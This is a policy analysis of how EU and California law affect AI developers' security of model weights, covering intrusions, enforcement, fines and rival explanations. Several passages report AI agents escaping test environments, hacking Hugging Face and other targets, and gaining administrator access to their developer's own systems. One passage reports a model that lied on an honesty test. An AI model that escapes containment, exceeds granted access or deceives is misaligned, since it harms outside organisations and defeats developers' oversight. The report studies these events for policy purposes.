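Cathedral, a security startup founded in 2026 by former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, said in October that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. It said the agents exploited flaws in business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises the *Washington Post*'s report on the intrusion.

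Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached some sales, human resources and IT systems, as Chowdhary's *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026) also reported. But it described the event differently, telling the *Post* that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, given up, and then attacked another company's product that Anthropic used. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it shut off the access the same day, and that it had no evidence anyone else had exploited the flaws. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news summary by AiSeek, reports that Anthropic also said Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

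The two accounts of how long it took may both be true, if Cathedral counted only the time spent on the route that worked. Both companies also had an interest in how the story was received. Cathedral sells security, and investors had valued it at $1.4 billion within months of its founding. Anthropic published its share prospectus on the day the *Post*'s story appeared.

Anthropic and Cathedral also disagreed about the rules: Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the terms of Anthropic's bug bounty, while Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* does not cover systems that a service provider owns or runs, even when they use an Anthropic web address. This exclusion is reasonable because Anthropic may not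 be able to authorise attacks on another company's software. But a thief would ignore it, and researchers who follow it will leave those systems untested.

The intrusion is evidence about general company security, which Appendix 4.1 of the Code covers. If Anthropic's account is right, the attackers either could not reach the systems that hold the weights or did not try, and the public cannot tell which. The stolen information could still have helped someone steal weights later. Salary details and internal messages show who does what and who might be unhappy, which is useful for phishing and bribery, two of the ways to obtain weights that RAND listed.

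An unnamed Trump administration official told the *Post* that if new founders could do this, "potentially, the Chinese aren't far behind". This is a fair worry about business software but a weaker argument about model weights, because Cathedral did not show that it could get from the software to the weights.

### The arrest at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. Federal agents arrested an engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported the allegations and the company's response.

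Prosecutors say cameras recorded the engineer about six times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to use. The room itself had no camera then. OpenAI added one, and prosecutors allege that it filmed him entering and checking behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) added that he had joined OpenAI in July 2025, that the device's contents were encrypted, and that security staff later found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet.

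OpenAI said it had used its own models to help trace the device, referred the matter to the FBI and dismissed the employee. It said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He has not been convicted, and the defence asked the public to withhold judgment. The complaint did not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

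If the allegations are true, the recorder might have captured research insights or business plans from an executive meeting, but not model weights. The case does support the Code's inclusion of insiders in every Security Goal. The evidence about OpenAI's defences is mixed. Staff found the recorder quickly, about two days after someone installed it, but prosecutors allege that an employee had been able to enter an executive room without permission and leave it there.

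### Why few known thefts prove little

No one has publicly confirmed that anyone stole weights in either incident. Some thefts may go unnoticed, so the lack of confirmation is not evidence that the legal duties worked.

Anthropic's own test incidents show that a breach can go unnoticed for months. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* noted that the earliest of the three break-ins by Claude models dated from April 2026. Anthropic had transcripts of what its models did, but it found this break-in only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure of a similar incident prompted a review of 141,006 test runs. A company looking for a skilled human thief would have no such transcripts, and the thief would be trying to hide.

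Outsiders can also use a model without permission and without taking its weights. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The group then used the model regularly, though not for hacking, according to *Misuse of Anthropic's Mythos Vulnerability Detector Exposes Platforms to Cybersecurity Risk*. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems. This case, the Cathedral intrusion and the OpenAI arrest could all be counted as breaches, but none was a theft of weights.

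A company that discovers a theft may also keep it secret, and reports to regulators can stay confidential. Attack rates change too. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* observed that Mythos had sharply increased the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights. Anthropic's defences could therefore improve while its weights became more likely to be stolen.

A year with no publicly known theft is weak evidence that no weights were stolen, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose attackers make 40 serious attempts a year to steal weights across all frontier developers, and 5 per cent succeed. Developers notice half of the thefts, and half of those become public. On average, the public would learn of one theft every two years. If the thefts are independent, the chance of a year with no publicly known theft is about 61 per cent.

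Suppose that a law halves the attackers' success rate. The chance of a year with no known theft rises from 61 per cent to about 78 per cent, so such a year is only about 1.3 times as likely as it would be if the law did nothing. If attackers also double their attempts, the chance falls back to 61 per cent, and the improvement in defences can't be seen in the count of known thefts.

A successful law could even increase the number of known thefts. The Code calls for alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, and a company that sets up these alerts may discover thefts it would previously have missed.

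## Have regulators enforced the duties?

No regulator is publicly known to have penalised a developer for failing to protect its model weights. The European Commission came closest in August 2026, when it asked leading developers how they prevent theft of their models. California sued OpenAI in November after the company's AI agents attacked another business, but the case is based on older laws and is not about stolen weights.

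Enforcement can change a company's conduct only if the regulator can learn of a failure, act on it and impose a penalty large enough to matter. The EU is entitled to more information about weights than California and can impose much larger fines, but California has so far been more willing to go to court.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* described supervision before that date as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires them to ensure adequate cybersecurity.

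Some of these questions were about weight security. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know whether companies had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and above all how they stopped people or AI from stealing them. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' security recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release.

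Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months, so a request is not a sign of suspicion. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received requests, but most of them were probably asked about copyright. Euractiv reported that the copyright questions went to more than 30 companies.

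A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine. The requests are therefore the best evidence so far that the EU duty has put pressure on developers to change their security practices as well as their documents. A developer that could not explain how it guards its weights had a reason to improve its security before replying. Neither the questions nor the answers are public, so it is not known whether any developer did so.

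The Commission's later statements concerned AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about these attacks, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. "Fully enforced" overstated the Commission's record, because its known formal steps were requests for information. No fine, corrective order or formal proceeding over weight security is publicly known.

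### How the AI Office could learn of a failure

For each new model covered by the Code's safety chapter, the AI Office should hold a Model Report that includes the developer's Security Goal and defences. The Office does not appear to have published the number of reports it has received or its assessment of them.

Incident reports are another source. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act. Both accounts could be right, because the Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and does not stop it from telling the public first. In either case, the regulator depended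 on the company for information about the hack.

The AI Office has also opened reporting channels that do not depend on the developer. Anyone can file a complaint, and people who work with AI providers can report violations in confidence. Gao reported that businesses that build products on a model can complain about its provider's cybersecurity. These businesses rarely see how the provider stores its weights, so an employee with access to the systems is much more likely to know about a weakness.

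Regulators need staff to check what companies tell them, and the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can evaluate a model even before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), but testing what a model can do reveals little about whether an intruder could copy its weights. To assess that, the AI Office would need access logs, results of mock attacks and people able to judge them.

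### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars in fines.

The allegation concerns OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. As Gallagher explained, the Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that rating against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

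OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on an ability that the company cannot reliably measure, so an outsider can hardly ever show that they are required.

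OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Attorney General's office said only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", Fortune reported. No investigation, ruling or penalty over the release is publicly known, so whether OpenAI complied remains unresolved.

OpenAI had not yet published its separate framework for regulators, so the *Preparedness Framework* was the obvious document for the state to enforce. Since May 2026, a prosecutor making the same complaint would probably have to find a similar promise in the framework for regulators.

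### Why security clauses are harder to enforce

The rule in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was fairly specific because it tied a named rating to a type of safeguard, but most published promises about weights are looser. OpenAI's framework for regulators promises "regular review" of access to sensitive systems, which a company could claim to have done whether it reviewed access every month or every three years. Meta has promised protection as far as is "commercially practicable", which lets the company decide how much security it can afford.

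A breach is much easier to spot when the commitment includes a number. Gallagher described how xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a coding model, so whether it had broken its promise was still in dispute. But critics could state the discrepancy in one sentence, and xAI had to explain the exception.

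Outsiders could also see the relevant facts in both disputes, because xAI's model had a score and OpenAI had published a safety report. Developers publish nothing comparable about weights. Even if a company made a clear promise, such as a twice-yearly check of every account with access to its weights, only its own records would show whether it had kept it. To enforce a security clause, the state therefore needs both a precise promise and access to internal evidence.

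### California's case against OpenAI

After the Hugging Face hack, the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

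California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes his newsletter as saying that the company had "failed to keep its models secure". The lawsuit is about models that got out of a test environment and attacked outside targets, although the phrase could suggest stolen weights. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

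In an allegation closer to weight security, the state says that swarms of OpenAI's experimental agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The state does not say in the complaint's introduction whether those systems held weights. If they did, the agents may have had the kind of access a thief would want. The Code calls for developers to guard against a model copying itself out of their systems.

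The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The remedies probably explain much of this choice. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, whereas SB 53 offers a capped penalty. SB 53 could still play a part, because unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, which could include a breach of SB 53. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, and SB 53 was written to deal with similar conduct.

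OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The dispute over evidence may matter more for protecting weights than the claims themselves. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But the state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, California struggled to get the facts about a widely reported attack even with subpoenas. It would have less to go on after an unpublicized theft of weights, which it might never learn about.

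California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of critical safety incidents, has taken no publicly known action on weight security. This is weak evidence that no weights were stolen, because developers don't have to report a theft that injured nobody.

### How detailed should frameworks be?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It describes SB 53 as a bargain. Because companies have most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them. In return, public bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

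Public disclosure and state oversight of weight security are both weak. Companies may redact cybersecurity details from their published frameworks, and California has no known programme for testing how well they guard their weights. More detailed frameworks would help only if someone could check them. Ziosi et al. conclude that the state needs more capacity to evaluate AI systems and that the government must receive enough information about serious incidents.

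A company could publish many checkable promises without helping anyone steal its weights. It could name the attackers it aims to stop, say how often it reviews access to the weights, and commit to yearly mock attacks by an outside firm. The more sensitive promises could go in the unredacted copy that SB 53 requires it to keep.

Few companies are likely to volunteer such detail while SB 53 gives them a reason to promise less, so getting it would probably take a stronger law. OpenAI asked for one in August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported the company's view that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI gave up little by asking while it faced criticism, and the request does not show that it would welcome every new duty. For weights, the most useful amendments would set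 a minimum list of attackers and require developers to report thefts even when nobody is hurt.

### How large the penalties are

Gallagher compared SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. The table compares the two laws at that revenue, at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, and at Anthropic's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

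| Annual revenue | SB 53 maximum as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn $1 million | EU maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | About 17 hours | €15 million |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | About 26 minutes | $600 million |
| $67 billion | 0.0015% | About 8 minutes | $2 billion |

The Commission bases its maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, so a fast-growing company faces a lower maximum than its current revenue suggests. In California, penalties for several violations could add up, but no court has decided how to count violations under SB 53.

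Companies also have to consider how likely a penalty is. As an invented example, suppose that better weight security would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue $50 million a year, and that without it the company has a 10 per cent chance of being caught and fined the maximum. The expected EU fine would be $60 million, slightly more than the security. The expected penalty under SB 53 would be $100,000 per violation, so it would take 500 violations for the expected penalty to match the cost of the security. With EU fines this large, the chance of detection matters more than the maximum. If that chance fell to 5 per cent, the expected EU fine would be $30 million, and paying for security would no longer be the cheaper choice.

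### What might deter more than a fine

Fines are only part of the cost of a violation. If an official finding of poor security drove away customers who provide 1 per cent of a company's $20 billion revenue, the company would lose $200 million, or 200 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. Business customers can also write security requirements into their contracts, and leave or claim damages if the company breaks them. For a company that sells to banks and governments, losing customers or paying damages may well be a stronger threat than a fine.

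The Commission can also withdraw a model, which could cost a company more than a fine. A company that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU would lose about 5 per cent of its annual revenue if all its models were withdrawn for three months, while the maximum fine is 3 per cent. The Commission would need strong grounds to withdraw a model and has not done so to date.

A signatory that abandoned the Code would lose a smaller advantage as well, because Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. It would also give up legal certainty, as Meta did.

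Companies do respond to publicity. OpenAI answered the Midas Project in the press within days, and it published reports on the Hugging Face hack before California sued. But California was already investigating by the autumn, so it is hard to separate the effects of bad publicity and the threat of a lawsuit.

Most of these pressures start only when outsiders learn of a failure, and poor weight security can stay hidden even after a theft. Employees can report problems earlier, because they may see that too many people can copy the weights or that nobody reads the access logs. SB 53's whistleblower protections and the AI Office's confidential channel make reporting less risky for some employees.

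## What else could explain the changes?

Developers had reasons besides the EU Code and SB 53 to protect their model weights. Their models were becoming more dangerous and more valuable, a Google engineer had already stolen AI secrets, and customers, competitors and critics were paying attention to security. These pressures existed before the EU duty began in August 2025, and most grew over the following year, so better security after that date doesn't by itself show that the legal duties had an effect.

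The possible causes would lead to different changes. A developer that fears theft has reason to harden its systems but little reason to describe them, because a description could help a thief. A company can comply with SB 53 by describing the security it already has. The Code requires controls, but developers send most of the descriptions to the regulator rather than the public. Newly published text is therefore better explained by SB 53 than by fear of theft, while new controls that a company barely mentions in public could result from fear of theft or from the Code.

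The table gives a rough judgement of each rival cause.

| Cause | Strength before August 2025 | Change in 2025–26 | Would mainly change | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Strong at a few companies | Rose with each major model | Practice and text | Upgrades around the release of a more capable model |
| Fear of theft | Strong | Rose | Practice | Tighter access and monitoring, few published details |
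| Commercial value | Strong | Rose with revenue | Practice | Steady spending on all trade secrets |
| Customers and investors | Moderate | Rose from December 2025 | Practice and private documents | Audits and certificates, first at companies with demanding buyers |
| Imitation and shared work | Moderate | Rose somewhat | Practice and text | Similar controls or wording, even at companies outside the Code |
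| Staff and public pressure | Weak on weights | Rose after the 2026 incidents | Text | Statements soon after an incident or criticism |

### More capable models

Many frameworks tie stronger security to capability thresholds, so a new model can trigger an upgrade whatever the law requires. Anthropic's ASL-3 upgrade of May 2025 was one example. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study, reports that Google also strengthened its security after finding that a version of its Gemini model was approaching the threshold for helping with damaging cyberattacks.

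Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This shows that test results can change what companies do, but many such safeguards filter users' requests and do not protect the model weights from theft.

If thresholds were the main cause, upgrades would cluster around model releases, and developers with weaker models would lag behind. Anthropic's security push of April 2026, which began within days of the Mythos announcement, fits this pattern. Thresholds would also lead developers to publish new text, because a developer that releases a model under its framework usually explains which protections it has applied.

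However, the effects of thresholds are hard to separate from those of the Code, because a more capable model can strengthen both the voluntary duty and the legal one. Developers control their own thresholds and can drop the upgrade attached to one, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with the upgrade for security against leading state-sponsored groups. Thresholds cannot fully explain the changes, because a company also needs a reason to keep them.

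### The Ding case and official warnings

The theft behind the best-known prosecution over AI secrets happened years before either duty. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was founding an AI company in China, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

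The stolen pages described Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one system for training large models. The department does not list model weights as part of the theft. Even so, the case gave every developer a reason to worry about its own staff. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge found that the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. That offers developers little reassurance, because Ding still got the files out.

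Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The trade secret convictions stood. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US had imposed sanctions on entities tied to Ding.

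If the case changed practice, it probably did so before the legal duties applied, because the main allegations had been public since 2024 and security teams learned little new from the verdict. Still, the verdict came four weeks after SB 53 took effect, so a company that tightened its insider controls in February 2026 could have been reacting to either the law or the verdict.

Official warnings increased at about the same time as the duties. CSIS noted that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for preventing malicious actors from stealing advanced American technology. The plan was released in July 2025, the same month as the final Code. Lawfare reported that in the defence policy act of December 2025, Congress told the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

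President Trump went further on 5 June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form voluntary partnerships to help companies secure their most advanced AI. The help could include threat intelligence, joint mock attacks, staff vetting and better protection for data centres. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that a separate executive order on AI security also relied heavily on voluntary cooperation.

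The 120 days ended in early October, so these partnerships came too late to explain Anthropic's April push or the frameworks that developers published that spring. They may explain later changes, but would mostly affect companies' practices rather than their published policies, since companies are unlikely to disclose classified warnings or staff vetting results.

Government warnings also focus on states, which the Code's minimum list of attackers omits. A developer that starts to defend against states could be responding to the warnings, or it could have concluded that states are among the "expected" attackers the Code also requires it to cover. xAI added state-sponsored actors to its Security Goal 25 days after the memorandum. It used the Code's terminology, but the timing fits both explanations.

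### Distillation is not weight theft

Many of the 2026 warnings about stolen AI concerned distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

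Defense One (2026) reported that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month in a letter to members of Congress. The accusations are based on the companies' own findings about their competitors, though Anthropic said industry partners had corroborated some of its evidence.

A distiller works through the same interface as an ordinary customer and never touches the weights.

| | Distillation | Weight theft |
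|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | The model's answers | The model itself |
| What remains to be done | Train another model to imitate it | Find enough computing power to run it |
| Usual route | Customer accounts, often fraudulent | Servers, staff or suppliers |
| Main defences | Identity checks, detection of unusual patterns of queries | Access limits, encryption, limits on outgoing data |

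News reports and politicians often blur the difference between stealing a model's weights and distilling its capabilities. In April 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios published a memo about Chinese distillation campaigns. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks, which sounds like a break-in. AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) more accurately described the same memo as an accusation that they were extracting capabilities from American systems. That week, a House committee advanced a bill with "Model Theft" in its title, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* said it would identify and punish those who extract capabilities from models.

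Distillation gave developers a strong reason to spend more on security in 2026, but mostly on security other than weight protection. Anthropic responded with better detection, stricter checks on certain types of account, and work on making Claude's outputs less useful for training competitors' models. None of these would stop an employee from copying the weights, so a researcher who counted them as weight security would wrongly conclude that it had improved. SB 53's weight clause doesn't cover distillation either, because distillation neither alters nor transfers the weights.

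The copying may still be indirectly linked to weight security. According to the Washington Examiner, Kratsios said that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the American models. A competitor that wants those capabilities, or loses its fraudulent accounts, would have more reason to try to steal the weights.

### Commercial value and demanding customers

Even without any law, a company would protect its weights as it protects other trade secrets. The weights' commercial value rose quickly, with Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripling during 2026. That increase would lead a company to spend more on guarding its training methods and business plans as well as its weights, but it gives the company no reason to publish details of how it protects them.

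Commercial value is a limited explanation, because a company counts its own losses and may ignore harm to others. Mitch and colleagues found this problem in the nuclear and chemical industries, where a security failure can hurt the public more than the company. A developer might similarly pay to protect its weights from competitors but spend too little protecting them from terrorists, who would not take its customers.

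Large customers can also demand better security. Section 1513 of the US defence policy act of December 2025 tells the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The law firm Crowell & Moring explained in a note to clients, *CMMC for AI?* (2026), that the Pentagon must then write the framework into its contracting rules. The advocacy group ARI, which had campaigned for the section, said that the framework would cover the theft of systems and data and give suppliers a market incentive to protect their models.

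Congress enacted this section on 18 December, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. A developer that sold to the Pentagon and improved its security in early 2026 therefore had at least two American laws to consider. Neither required specific controls yet, because the Pentagon still had to write its framework. A bill in Congress would add pressure by counting the theft of weights as a "covered incident" for companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon.

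If government customers were the main cause, companies that sell to them would change first and send them the evidence. Businesses that buy AI have a similar influence, though mostly on general company security. Mitch and colleagues pointed out that purchasing rules affect only developers that want the contracts, and that very strict rules could deter some of them.

Concern about investors may explain the more recent changes. Anthropic filed its share prospectus in October 2026, six months after its security push began, but it had probably started preparing the filing before the push. A company that plans to sell shares has a reason to avoid a theft just beforehand. Insurers could charge more to companies with weak protection, but there is little public evidence that they have influenced how developers guard their weights.

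### Shared work and imitation

Developers also learn from each other. In March 2025, four months before the final Code, members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that the shared information had supported members' efforts to improve safety and security. However, the Forum was assessing its own work, and much of the information concerned ways to misuse models.

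The Frontier Model Forum also publishes what its members agree on. Its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices began a series based on members' published documents and discussions with their security experts. The Forum's *Publications* page lists more recent briefs on incident reporting (May 2026) and the security of AI agents (June 2026).

Competition law limits this cooperation. Just Security cited a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that companies were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. This uncertainty may not apply to every kind of threat, but it suggests that the Forum's agreement did not remove all the barriers to sharing information.

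Shared work would make members' controls more alike, including at Meta, which refused to sign the Code. Companies can also copy each other's published text, which takes less effort, as the identical sentences in the OpenAI and xAI frameworks show. But if one company writes a passage to satisfy SB 53 and another copies it, the law indirectly caused the copy too.

The security measures in laws, bills and voluntary frameworks can overstate or understate what developers do in practice. CSIS compared nine such documents and found security measures such as weight protection in all but one. The exception was Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law, even though Anthropic had published more about its own weight security than most of its competitors.

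### Staff and critics

Some staff were dissatisfied with safety and security before the laws applied. Mitch and colleagues cited a 2024 press report in which former employees of leading developers described a lax approach to both, which they attributed to a desire not to slow progress. Employees can see problems that outsiders can't, so their complaints could change practice without producing any public text. But security also makes some of their work harder, and a researcher who needs approval each time an experiment uses the weights may well press for fewer controls.

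The public put little pressure on developers to secure their weights before August 2025, partly because outsiders could observe little of what developers did. That pressure grew when the 2026 incidents drew attention to developers' defences in general. Most of those incidents involved models that attacked other organisations, so the public had more reason to demand better containment than better protection against theft. Companies responded with statements, investigations and new controls on testing, usually within weeks. If a change follows an incident that quickly and addresses the same weakness, the incident probably did more to cause it than a law that had already applied for months.

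### Why willing companies might still need a law

Some of these pressures work against security. Strong protection costs money and slows research, and Anthropic had to pause most new product features during its April push. Mitch and colleagues warned that a developer may be reluctant to invest in security if it believes its competitors are not doing the same. Google and Anthropic have both used a version of this argument to explain why they recommend SL4 for the whole industry but do not commit to adopting it alone.

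This can stop two companies from improving their security even when both want to. Suppose, as an invented example, that better security would save each company $100 million a year in expected losses from theft and cost $60 million. If only one company improves, it also loses $80 million of business to its faster competitor, which gains the same amount. The table shows the result for one company.

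| | Competitor improves | Competitor does not |
|---|---|---|
| Company improves | Gains $40 million | Loses $40 million |
| Company does not | Gains $80 million | No change |

Whatever the competitor does, the company is $40 million better off if it does not improve. The competitor faces the same choice, so neither improves, although both would gain $40 million if they improved together.

A law that applies to both can solve this problem if the expected penalty for weak security is more than $40 million. In the earlier example of a company with $20 billion in revenue, the expected EU fine was $60 million, which would be enough. The expected penalty under SB 53 was far too small.

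A company can therefore be sincere when it says it wanted to improve its security anyway, and the law may still have made the difference. The company may have wanted everyone to improve. Mitch and colleagues describe a similar case in the American electricity industry, where an industry group ran voluntary reliability and security standards that some companies did not fully follow. The group asked for legal powers to enforce them, and Congress granted these in 2005.

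An industry can also enforce security standards without a law, as the payment card industry did with a standard it created itself. The Frontier Model Forum could in principle do something similar, but it shares information and documents good practice, which is very different from penalising a member that falls behind.

A law can remove a company's fear of losing out to competitors only if it sets a common minimum and gives the company confidence that its competitors meet it. The Code sets a minimum for its signatories, but companies cannot see whether their competitors comply. SB 53 lets companies read each other's frameworks, but a framework may not firmly commit to stopping any particular kind of attacker. Neither law offers much reassurance about foreign developers it does not cover, and Mitch and colleagues warned that strict American rules could give Chinese competitors an advantage.

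## Which comparisons could isolate the effect of law?

A law's effect on a developer is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the law (the counterfactual). Researchers can observe only what it did, so they have to estimate the counterfactual, such as what Anthropic would have done in 2026 if California had not passed SB 53. They can do this through a comparison, such as with the same company at an earlier date, another company, or another part of the same company's work. Each comparison depends on an assumption, and for weight security most of these assumptions are doubtful.

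Medical researchers avoid much of this problem by assigning treatments at random, but no legislature assigned security duties to AI developers that way. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that AI policy should draw on a wider range of evidence, including historical cases and simulations. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said it was too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements would affect companies' practices or the resulting risks.

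### Before and after each legal date

The simplest comparison is between a developer's framework before a duty began and its framework afterwards. This assumes that nothing else would have changed the framework in between, but models became more capable, fear of theft grew, and some developers may have revised early because they expected the law. The EU duty, SB 53 and the Commission's enforcement powers also all began between August 2025 and August 2026, so a single revision can follow two or three of them.

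Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, made a comparison of this kind. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments through 12 revisions. For the eight revisions that developers explained in a changelog or announcement, Zhu calculated the share of material changes that the explanation did not clearly identify. SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes, so this share might have fallen after the law took effect. The share was 60 per cent for the three revisions before 1 January 2026 and 67 per cent for the five afterwards. Zhu drew no causal conclusion from so few revisions.

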